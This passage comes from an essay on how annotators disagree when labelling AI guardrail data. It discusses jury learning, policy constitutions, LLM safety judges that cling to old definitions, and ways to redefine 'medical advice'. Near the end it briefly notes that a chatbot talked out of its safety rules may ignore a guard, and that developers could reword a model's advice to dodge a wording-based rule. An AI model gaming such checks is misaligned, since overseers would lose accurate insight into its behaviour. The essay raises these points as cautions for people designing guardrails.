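
If the company gave two seats to pharmacists and one to a patient, only 39% of the juries would label the reply "advice", and the verdict would be "information". The predicted opinions are the same in both cases, and a soft label for all twenty annotators would be 0.5. The system can search for the smallest change in seats that would reverse a verdict. It can also vary the jury by topic, for example by reserving six of twelve seats for women when a comment mentions #MeToo.

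Gordon and colleagues tested jury learning on social media comments that 17,280 annotators had rated for toxicity from 0 to 4. Its predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary classifier that makes one prediction for everyone. The ordinary classifier did worst for Black annotators, with an average error of 1.12, compared with 0.65 for jury learning. When predicting the average rating of ten annotators, jury learning had an error of 0.27, compared with 0.41 for the ordinary classifier.

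The team also asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries. The 16 juries it could analyse had 2.9 times as many non-White members as the original pool of annotators, and using them changed 14% of the classifications. The language models in these tests are old. Some later systems still use special architectures, while others give examples of a person's past labels to a general language model.

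### How predictable people are

The 2025 Learning with Disagreements competition had a perspectivist track, in which teams predicted the label that each annotator would give. Leonardelli and colleagues compared the systems with a baseline that always guessed the most frequent label. Lower errors are better:

| Task | Annotators | Baseline error | Best system's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irony | 506 | 0.316 | 0.289 |
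| Sarcasm | 872 | 0.239 | 0.156 |
| Paraphrase | 4 | 0.362 | 0.080 |
| Inference | 4 | 0.345 | 0.124 |

For irony, only the winning team beat the baseline by a statistically significant margin, and it still got 29% of the labels wrong. Leonardelli and colleagues suggest the large number of annotators made the task hard. That can't be the whole explanation, because the sarcasm data had more annotators, with fewer labels from each, and systems beat the baseline by much more there. Sarcasm ratings ran from 1 to 6, so a system could gain by learning who tends to give high scores. The best results for paraphrase and inference again came from systems that used the annotators' written explanations.

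Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea to safety in *PluriHarms*. They had 100 Americans rate the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts, many chosen because they were borderline, on a scale from 0 to 100. GPT-4.1 then predicted each person's ratings of 50 of the prompts. Its average error was about 26 points with no examples, 25 with the average ratings of the other 100 prompts, 23 with only a written summary of the person's values, and 20 with the person's own ratings of the other 100. Individual examples help, but an error of 20 points is still large for a guard that must judge borderline cases. Some of the gain may again come from learning how high a person's ratings generally are.

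An operator will seldom have 100 ratings from any one annotator. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (Lowmanstone, Sivakumar et al., 2026) tested 15 algorithms on 46 datasets. Predictions were worse for annotators who often disagreed with the others, which is a problem for perspectivists, whose main aim is to preserve dissenting views. Annotators who had supplied few labels were not significantly harder to predict, but this doesn't show that a few labels are enough. Some of the algorithms predict averages, which extra labels hardly improve, and the analysis gave more weight to annotators with more test labels. Every annotator also had at least one label in the training data.

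Modelling annotators individually helps little when the training data contains no labels from them. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on five kinds of judgment, including the politeness of emails and the DICES safety ratings. Adding an annotator's ID number to each text made the model much better at predicting that person's labels on new texts. For annotators who were not in the training data, adding either an ID or their age, gender, race and education improved predictions at most negligibly. The competition did not test predictions for new annotators, because every annotator in its test data had also appeared in training.

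### Predicting how a user will hear a reply

These methods are attractive for disputes about force because they could model the person addressed. On Kukla's theory and McDonald's later one, what an utterance does depends partly on how the hearer takes it, which annotators usually can't observe. A model that predicted "this user would hear Reply B as an instruction" would supply some of the missing evidence. Intentionalists could use it too, since a user who hears an instruction may act on it whether or not the chatbot gave one.

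Annotators for the datasets above were not asked that question. Li and colleagues told their raters to imagine that an assistant had answered the prompt helpfully and accurately, so they rated the harm an answer might do, not the speech act performed in giving it. Judging irony and sarcasm is closer to judging force, because the reader has to work out whether the writer means the words literally. The sarcasm dataset also includes ratings by the people who wrote the responses, so researchers could compare what the writers intended with how each observer interpreted it. A similar dataset for advice would need people who take warfarin to read replies as if they had asked the question, and to say whether they had been told something or told to do something. A model trained on labels from ordinary annotators would only learn to predict how overhearers react.

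Even with such data, a guard would have to predict the reactions of users who had never labelled anything. Most of the evidence is against using demographic groups as a substitute. Orlikowski and colleagues found that demographic details improved predictions for annotators in the training data, but mainly for those whose combination of age, gender, race and education was unique. The model was apparently using the combination to identify the individual. Predictions did not consistently improve for people with common combinations. In Li and colleagues' data, demographic and psychological traits explained about 2% of the variation in ratings, or 7% when the analysis allowed traits to interact.

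There is also some evidence that demographic information improves predictions. In jury learning, knowing only the annotators' groups lowered the error from 0.90 to 0.81, though the combination of seven traits may identify many individuals there too. One team in the 2025 competition found that nationality and ethnicity helped its model, but the winning team found that demographics made almost no difference. Orlikowski and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Fleisig and others in which demographics improved predictions and annotator IDs made them worse.

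These studies may have used the wrong traits for modelling judgements of force. Whether someone hears Reply B as an instruction could depend on how far she trusts chatbots, how often she deals with doctors, or how anxious she is about bleeding. Her age and education only weakly indicate any of these. Orlikowski and colleagues discuss a 2024 study of sexism by Jiang and colleagues, which found that attitudes related to the task mattered more than demographics.

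The user's own earlier messages may be a better source of evidence. *Learning Moral Diversity* (2026) describes methods that adapt a model to a new annotator from a few labelled examples, and a conversation can contain similar examples. If a user responds to a general remark about a drug with "OK, I'll stop taking it", a guard could reasonably predict that she will treat the next general remark the same way. But it would have no such evidence when she asks her first question.

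### Whether a dissenting label is an error

A company might object that it wrote the policy and hired annotators to apply it, not to give their own perspectives. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, clarifies this objection by distinguishing three roles that annotators can have. They may extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to consider. They may supply evidence, either about a fact or about what a community thinks. Or they may have authority of their own, as representatives of the public. Coyne's subject is RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains chatbots on people's ratings of their replies, but the distinctions apply equally well to guardrail labels.

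| Role | Whom to recruit | What to do when annotators split |
|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgment | People who judge as the designers would | Follow the designers |
| Evidence about a fact | People who know the subject | Usually take the majority |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample | Keep the share who chose each label |
| Authority | A random, representative sample | Use a rule that people can accept as fair |

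High agreement is a sensible goal if annotators are extending the designers' judgment or reporting a fact. Coyne argues that if they represent a divided public, there is no reason to expect them to agree, and removing those who dissent defeats the purpose of representing that public.

Most guardrail labelling looks like extension, since the annotators receive a fixed policy text. An annotator who reads the policy differently from its author has then made a mistake, and a model that accurately predicts her reading reproduces it. In some disputes, this is a decisive objection to modelling individual annotators. For example, if a policy permits advice that carries a disclaimer, an annotator who rejects such advice because she dislikes chatbots is not contributing a valuable perspective.

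A perspectivist can reply that the author may have no judgment about Reply B to extend. The policy uses the word "advice" and leaves its meaning to ordinary usage. Coyne allows for this case, because designers may want their system to follow the community's judgments, and annotators should then represent the community instead of guessing the designers' opinions. An author who has a view can state it, and annotators who then disagree are mistaken about the policy. Models of individuals would still help to find these annotators, as would the annotator policy models of Oesterling and colleagues.

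Coyne's examples show how easy it is to confuse the roles. Researchers at DeepMind asked annotators whether a chatbot had broken rules such as "Do not offer financial advice", and Coyne took the wording to suggest that the annotators were detecting something objective. That is right for a reply such as "Sell your shares today". But if a reply says only that people near retirement usually hold fewer shares, annotators may know all the facts and still disagree about whether it offers advice. Their labels are then better evidence of how people interpret the reply than of whether it objectively offers advice.

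### Choosing the panel and the voting rule

A system must either show Reply B or hold it back, however many perspectives it models. If the seats on a simulated jury went to annotators at random, the median jury would normally side with the majority of the whole pool, and the company could have used an ordinary vote. Jury learning changes the outcome mainly when someone decides to give certain people more seats than their share of the pool would give them.

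Coyne classes jury learning under authority, but annotators get their authority from being a random or representative sample of the public, and the developer of a jury can choose any composition. In Gordon and colleagues' example of their system, a developer builds a jury, tests it privately and finds that its decisions make more sense to her and her community. She then invites others to help choose the final jury. Until then, she is using other people's predicted votes to extend her own judgment. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge this and hold the developer responsible for deciding whose voices count. Coyne warns of "responsibility laundering", in which a company presents its annotators as independent while keeping much of the control. A company would be doing this if it tried ten juries and published the verdict of the most convenient one.

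Simulating jurors weakens the claim to authority further, because they never see the reply or vote on it. A prediction of a pharmacist's vote is evidence of her opinion, perhaps good evidence, but she exercises no authority when a model predicts her vote.

The outcome depends on the voting rule as much as on who sits on the jury. If five of twelve simulated jurors object to Reply B, a majority rule allows it, but a blocking threshold of 0.2 stops it because only three objections are needed.

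The choice of jurors will not matter for every reply. The moderators' juries left 86% of the classifications unchanged, even though their members differed greatly from the original annotators. Before launching a guard, a company could therefore run several defensible juries on the same replies and debate their composition only for the categories where their verdicts differ.

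## Narrower definitions and separate questions

Soft labels and simulated juries both preserve the disagreement over Reply B ("People on warfarin are usually told to use paracetamol"). A company can instead try to prevent the disagreement by asking annotators something easier. It might write a longer definition of medical advice, replace the single label with several questions, or ask what the system should do with the reply.

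### Applying a rule or giving an opinion

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two ways of collecting labels. In descriptive annotation, annotators give their own opinions, and their disagreements are part of the result. In prescriptive annotation, they apply one belief set out in the guidelines, so a disagreement means that someone misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines need revision. If a dataset's creators aim for neither, its labels represent neither a range of opinion nor a consistent rule.

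To illustrate the difference, they randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups of 20. Each group labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

| What the group received | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| A question about criteria for hate speech, with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| The same question, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

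The short definition produced no more agreement than asking for opinions, and the annotators who had it disagreed about much the same posts as those who gave their opinions. When a guardrail policy defines a category in a sentence or two, its annotators may therefore be giving opinions while the company believes they are applying a rule. People could apply the detailed guidelines consistently, but their agreement can't show whether the guidelines drew the line in the right place.

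### A 300-line definition of harassment

*Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (Berlin and Swanda, 2026) takes prescriptive annotation much further. At Cisco, where Berlin and Swanda work, each safety category has its own "constitution", a document of required elements, exclusions, worked examples and rulings on difficult cases. Under the harassment constitution, which is more than 300 lines long, a conversation is harassment only if it has a real target, hostile personal intent and targeting behaviour such as threats or sustained abuse.

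Language models do most of the drafting and all of the routine labelling. Models from different companies label the same conversations, and when their labels differ, an AI tool traces the difference to a section of the constitution and drafts an amendment. A person then accepts, changes or rejects the amendment.

To test the method, Berlin and Swanda took 1,200 real ChatGPT conversations for each of three categories and weighted the results to resemble ordinary traffic. GPT-5.4 Mini and Claude Opus 4.6 disagreed about the user's intent in 22.9 conversations per 1,000 when given a one-paragraph definition of harassment, and in 0.4 when given the constitution, a 57-fold reduction. Other reductions were smaller. Disagreement between Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus for hateful content fell only from 2.5 to 1.7 per 1,000.

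Some of the improvement may come from a narrower category. Under the harassment constitution, readers should flag a conversation only when every required element is unambiguously present, and Berlin and Swanda report that this left as few as 16 positive cases. Two models that each flagged one conversation in 1,000 at random would disagree on only about two in 1,000. Without a chance-corrected figure, it is hard to tell how much of the fall in disagreement comes from better agreement about harassment and how much comes from less flagging.

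They also gave the full constitutions to human annotators, who labelled 392 conversations from HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. Their published rates imply roughly these numbers of conversations on which three readers failed to agree about the user's intent:

| Category | Three people | Three models |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 17 | 15 |
| Non-violent crime | 118 | 33 |
| Hate speech | 9 | 5 |

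One overlooked clause may account for most of the 118 splits on non-violent crime, which makes the large gap for that category less impressive than it looks. The constitution lists piracy as a crime, but only one annotator in four flagged "How can I download a copyrighted movie for free?", and about 100 of the conversations resembled that request. Two of four annotators did not flag as harassment a request for an anonymous note full of racial slurs against a Jewish classmate, probably because they had filed it under hate speech. The constitution itself was incomplete in at least one place, since it did not address an article claiming that the death toll of the Armenian genocide was inflated.

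None of the disagreements between humans that Berlin and Swanda print seems to concern what a speaker was doing. HarmBench consists of blunt prompts, such as "Write a convincing bomb threat," that are clearly requests. Force matters more in the remaining disagreements between models on the ChatGPT conversations. The largest groups included role-play aimed at real people and slurs in an educational setting. In those cases the models cited different clauses of the same 300-line document, and a human could choose between them only by deciding how suspicious to be of the user. The document did not settle when a slur counts as quoted.

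A consistent definition can also differ from what people mean by the word. The first harassment constitution excluded political criticism, and it missed 26 conversations that people had labeled as harassment. In 17 of these, the user wanted fabricated, defamatory material about a named politician. Amendments raised F1 against the human labels from 0.47 to 0.65, which is still well short of full agreement.

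### When the facts settle the answer

People can agree almost perfectly when they apply a written policy to a suitable task. Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same Operation, Different Permission*, studied guardrails that decide whether an AI agent has permission to act. They wrote 50 scenarios, each pairing one action with four sets of circumstances, two that permitted it and two that did not. Three annotators with security experience judged all 200 cases independently and were unanimous on 186 (Fleiss' kappa 0.91).

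In one scenario, Leah has an active delegation for refunds of up to $100, and an agent wants to refund $75. The annotator is given the policy and every relevant fact, and has to compare the two amounts and check that nobody has withdrawn the delegation. The guidelines included a permitted and a forbidden example for each type of permission, and annotators could mark a case as unclear. They also saw the four versions of each scenario together, which must have drawn their attention to the detail that changed.

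Jing and colleagues could even translate the policies into formal expressions, and two separate programs then reproduced 198 of the 200 labels. No one could do this for Reply B, because all the facts together don't determine whether it recommends paracetamol or reports a practice. A policy can make that judgement more like the refund case only by requiring annotators to use some observable feature, such as an imperative verb, to decide.

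### Judges that keep their old definition

A company that rewrites its policy also needs its models to follow the new version. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, gave 13 models altered definitions of safety. One definition classed any mention of self-harm as safe and any mention of sexual content as unsafe. Another classed even neutral information as unsafe if it mentioned a safety category, so "Where can I find resources on self-harm?" became a violation. On 779 items in four languages, the models should have changed more than 15% of their verdicts but changed only about 5%.

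Leaving out the definition altogether hardly affected accuracy under the ordinary policy. The models had apparently learned that policy, or something close to it, in training. A good score on a standard benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a guard model applies the policy text in its prompt.

When Alloula and colleagues kept the same altered rules but removed every mention of safety and called the labels "1" and "2", the models changed their verdicts more than twice as often, so they had not simply failed to understand the rules. Most also did well with an absurd policy under which only ball sports were unsafe, though the Claude models and a few others still flagged some ordinary harmful content that it allowed.

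*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) found models more responsive to policy changes. The models judged records of AI agents' actions under a strict policy and then a lenient one, and between 32% and 71% of their verdicts changed, nearly all from unsafe to safe. The two results conflict less than they appear to. Making a rule more lenient fits a distinction that models already draw, whereas declaring all talk of self-harm safe goes against their training. Weng and colleagues also measured mainly whether verdicts moved in the right direction, while Alloula and colleagues compared the number of changes with the number the new policy required.

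Trivial rewording also changed the judges' verdicts. Moving a policy's exceptions into a section at the front, without changing their content, reversed up to 9.1% of verdicts, on top of the share that changed when the same judge was given an identical prompt again. GPT-5.6, the largest model tested, showed no reversals above that baseline, so newer models may be less sensitive to rewording.

A company that adopts a narrow rule for medical advice risks having its guard continue to enforce a broad one. To check, the company can collect replies on which the two rules conflict, such as reports of common practice, and count how many verdicts change when it changes the policy. If too few change, renaming the labels "1" and "2" is easy to try.

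### Splitting the label

One label often has to combine the answers to several questions. Berlin and Swanda ask separately whether the user sought harm and whether harmful material appeared in the conversation. If a user asks for a defamatory message about a colleague and the chatbot refuses, the user sought harm but no harmful material appeared. If a user innocently asks for a summary of a forum thread and the summary repeats abuse, harmful material appeared even though the user didn't seek harm. With separate answers, a company can block the material without treating the user as an offender.

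Reynolds's separate judgements of task success and policy compliance follow the same principle. For medical advice, three questions would cover most of what annotators now have to compress into one answer:

- What does the wording do? It may state a fact, report what other people do, or tell the user to do something.
- How specific is the reply? It may discuss painkillers in general, name one, or give a dose that depends on the user's own details.
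- How much harm could follow if the user acted on it?

Two annotators who disagree about whether Reply B is advice could still give the same three answers: the reply reports a practice, names a drug, and is unlikely to hurt anyone at ordinary doses. Their disagreement would then be about how to combine those answers, which the policy can settle once for all annotators.

Answering the third question requires medical knowledge, and even experts may not answer it consistently. The psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study agreed poorly on both the severity and the likelihood of harm. *Guarding with Judgment* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) asked annotators separate questions about requests and replies, many of which involved images. Agreement was 93% on whether a given kind of risk was relevant (kappa 0.87) and 91% on whether the necessary evidence was available (0.82), but 85% on whether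 the risk was present (0.75). Asking separate questions shows which judgments are difficult but does not necessarily make them easier.

Another problem is that people seem to answer factual questions differently when they know that a violation depends on the answer. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, wrote simple rules for office clothes, school meals, dogs in flats and online comments. Some participants said whether an item had any of three features, such as a high sugar content, without knowing about the rule. Others saw the rule, which prohibited those features, and said whether the item broke it. In each setting, both groups judged 2,000 items, with 20 judgements per item from each group.

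Balagopalan and colleagues found more violations when they inferred them from factual answers than when they asked about violations directly. The average difference was under 8 percentage points for clothes and comments, and 15 to 20 points for meals and dogs. Part of the difference could arise because one "yes" out of three answers was enough for a violation. But participants who knew the rule also reported 11 of the 12 individual features less often. Telling the participants who gave factual answers what the judgement was for, without giving them the rule, did not close the gap.

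A guard that derives the label "medical advice" from answers to separate questions may therefore block replies that the same annotators would have let through. The guard could be at fault, or the annotators could be lenient with replies they like. Either way, a company should compare the derived verdicts with some that annotators give directly before it sets the rule for combining the answers.

### Choosing an action

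Annotators can also label the response that a text calls for. He et al. use four actions. "Allow" means ordinary help, "warn" means help with a warning or restriction, "review" means the system must first clarify or verify something, and "refuse" means a rule prohibits the help. When the text is a chatbot's draft reply, "warn" means the system should revise it before the user sees it.

Two annotators chose the same action in 85.5% of 27,819 cases (kappa 0.755) before disagreements were resolved. Their disagreements were mostly mild. Only 2% of these were between "allow" and "refuse", compared with about 28% if they had chosen at random in the same proportions. The most common disagreement, at 36%, was between "allow" and "warn", both of which give the user an answer.

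The hard decision remains even with the middle actions. He and colleagues also group "allow" with "warn", where the help goes ahead, and "review" with "refuse", where it does not. Under this grouping, 57% of the disagreements still affected whether the help went ahead. "Review" was also the hardest action for their guard to predict, with an F1 of 0.46 on drafted replies, compared with 0.90 for "allow".

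Even so, asking annotators to choose an action works better for a reply like B than asking them to choose a category. Two annotators might disagree about whether the reply is information or advice, but both notice that it omits the limit on how much paracetamol is safe with warfarin. Both could then choose "warn", and the system could add the limit without anyone deciding what speech act the reply performed.

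A guard can also leave the final decision to the chatbot. In *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (Huang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), the guard reads the user's message and writes a label and a short explanation. If the guard finds a concern, the system puts the explanation in front of the message, and the chatbot uses both to answer. For the warfarin question, the explanation might be that the user takes a drug with dangerous interactions and that the answer should mention the exceptions.

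The guard was right about 95% of harmless messages and 86% of harmful ones. The method adds 2% to 10% to response times, depending on how many messages are harmful. Its explanations improved GPT-4o-mini's answers to questions that tested honesty about the model's own limits. Answers written with the explanations won 69% of comparisons with the original answers and lost 28%. For messages with typing errors and similar noise, they won 63% and lost 34%.

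Those comparisons don't cover harmful requests, which are the main reason for having a guard. Huang and colleagues support their claim of fewer needless refusals largely with two worked examples. The design looks much less sensible for requests about nerve agents than for questions about headaches, partly because a chatbot that a user has talked out of its safety rules may ignore the guard's advice.

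### Redrafting "medical advice"

The most reliable redraft would probably go by wording alone:

*Label a reply "medical advice" if it tells the user to take, stop or avoid a treatment, using an imperative or a phrase such as "you should" or "I recommend". Ignore anything the reply only implies.*

Reply C ("Don't take it. Use paracetamol") breaks this rule, and replies A and B pass. Annotators would rarely need to work out what the chatbot was doing. Coders of counselling sessions follow similar rules and agree fairly well with one another.

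But the rule would miss many recommendations that patients hear every day. In *Decision Making about Localized Esophageal Cancer Treatment*, only about half of the clinicians explicitly advised a particular treatment, using words such as "advice" or "plan". Others showed their preference less directly. One nurse specialist said that "according to guidelines" the "most ideal treatment" was radiotherapy with chemotherapy, followed by surgery. She was reporting what the guidelines say, much as Reply B reports what people are told, but few patients would think she had no view of her own.

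In longer conversations, a rule based on wording can catch advice that it missed at first. *An absence of equipoise*, which examines surgeons' talk with women considering breast cancer surgery, found that some surgeons gave information and then made a firm statement such as "That's what you need to have done". An annotator would catch the firm statement, but a chatbot may stop after giving the information.

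Advice against a treatment may be easier to detect than advice for one. The review *Communication practices that encourage and constrain shared decision making in health‐care encounters* reports that clinicians use a narrower range of phrases to rule a treatment out, including "I don't recommend" and "I don't think we need to", than to recommend one. But Reply A ("Ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding in people who take warfarin") uses none of these phrases, and most users would still decide not to take ibuprofen after reading it.

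A second test can recover some of what the first one misses. It asks whether the reply names a treatment to use, in answer to a question about the user's own health. Here are both tests with an estimate of harm and a possible action:

| | Reply A | Reply B | Reply C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the wording tell the user to act? | No | No | Yes |
| Does it name a treatment to use, in answer to a question about the user's own health? | No | Yes | Yes |
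| Harm if followed | Low | Low at ordinary doses | Low at ordinary doses, but wrong about ibuprofen if a doctor has agreed to it |
| Possible action | Allow | Warn | Warn |

The second test requires the user's question as well as the reply, and it would also flag a neutral list of painkillers. If the company refused every flagged reply, people with headaches would get very little help. Adding an unnecessary warning does much less harm, so the broader test is more acceptable when the company only adds warnings.

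Keeping only the wording rule would also let a company's developers pass easily, by training the chatbot to word its advice as impersonally as the Parkinson's UK call-takers do. The number of violations would fall without changing which tablets users take.
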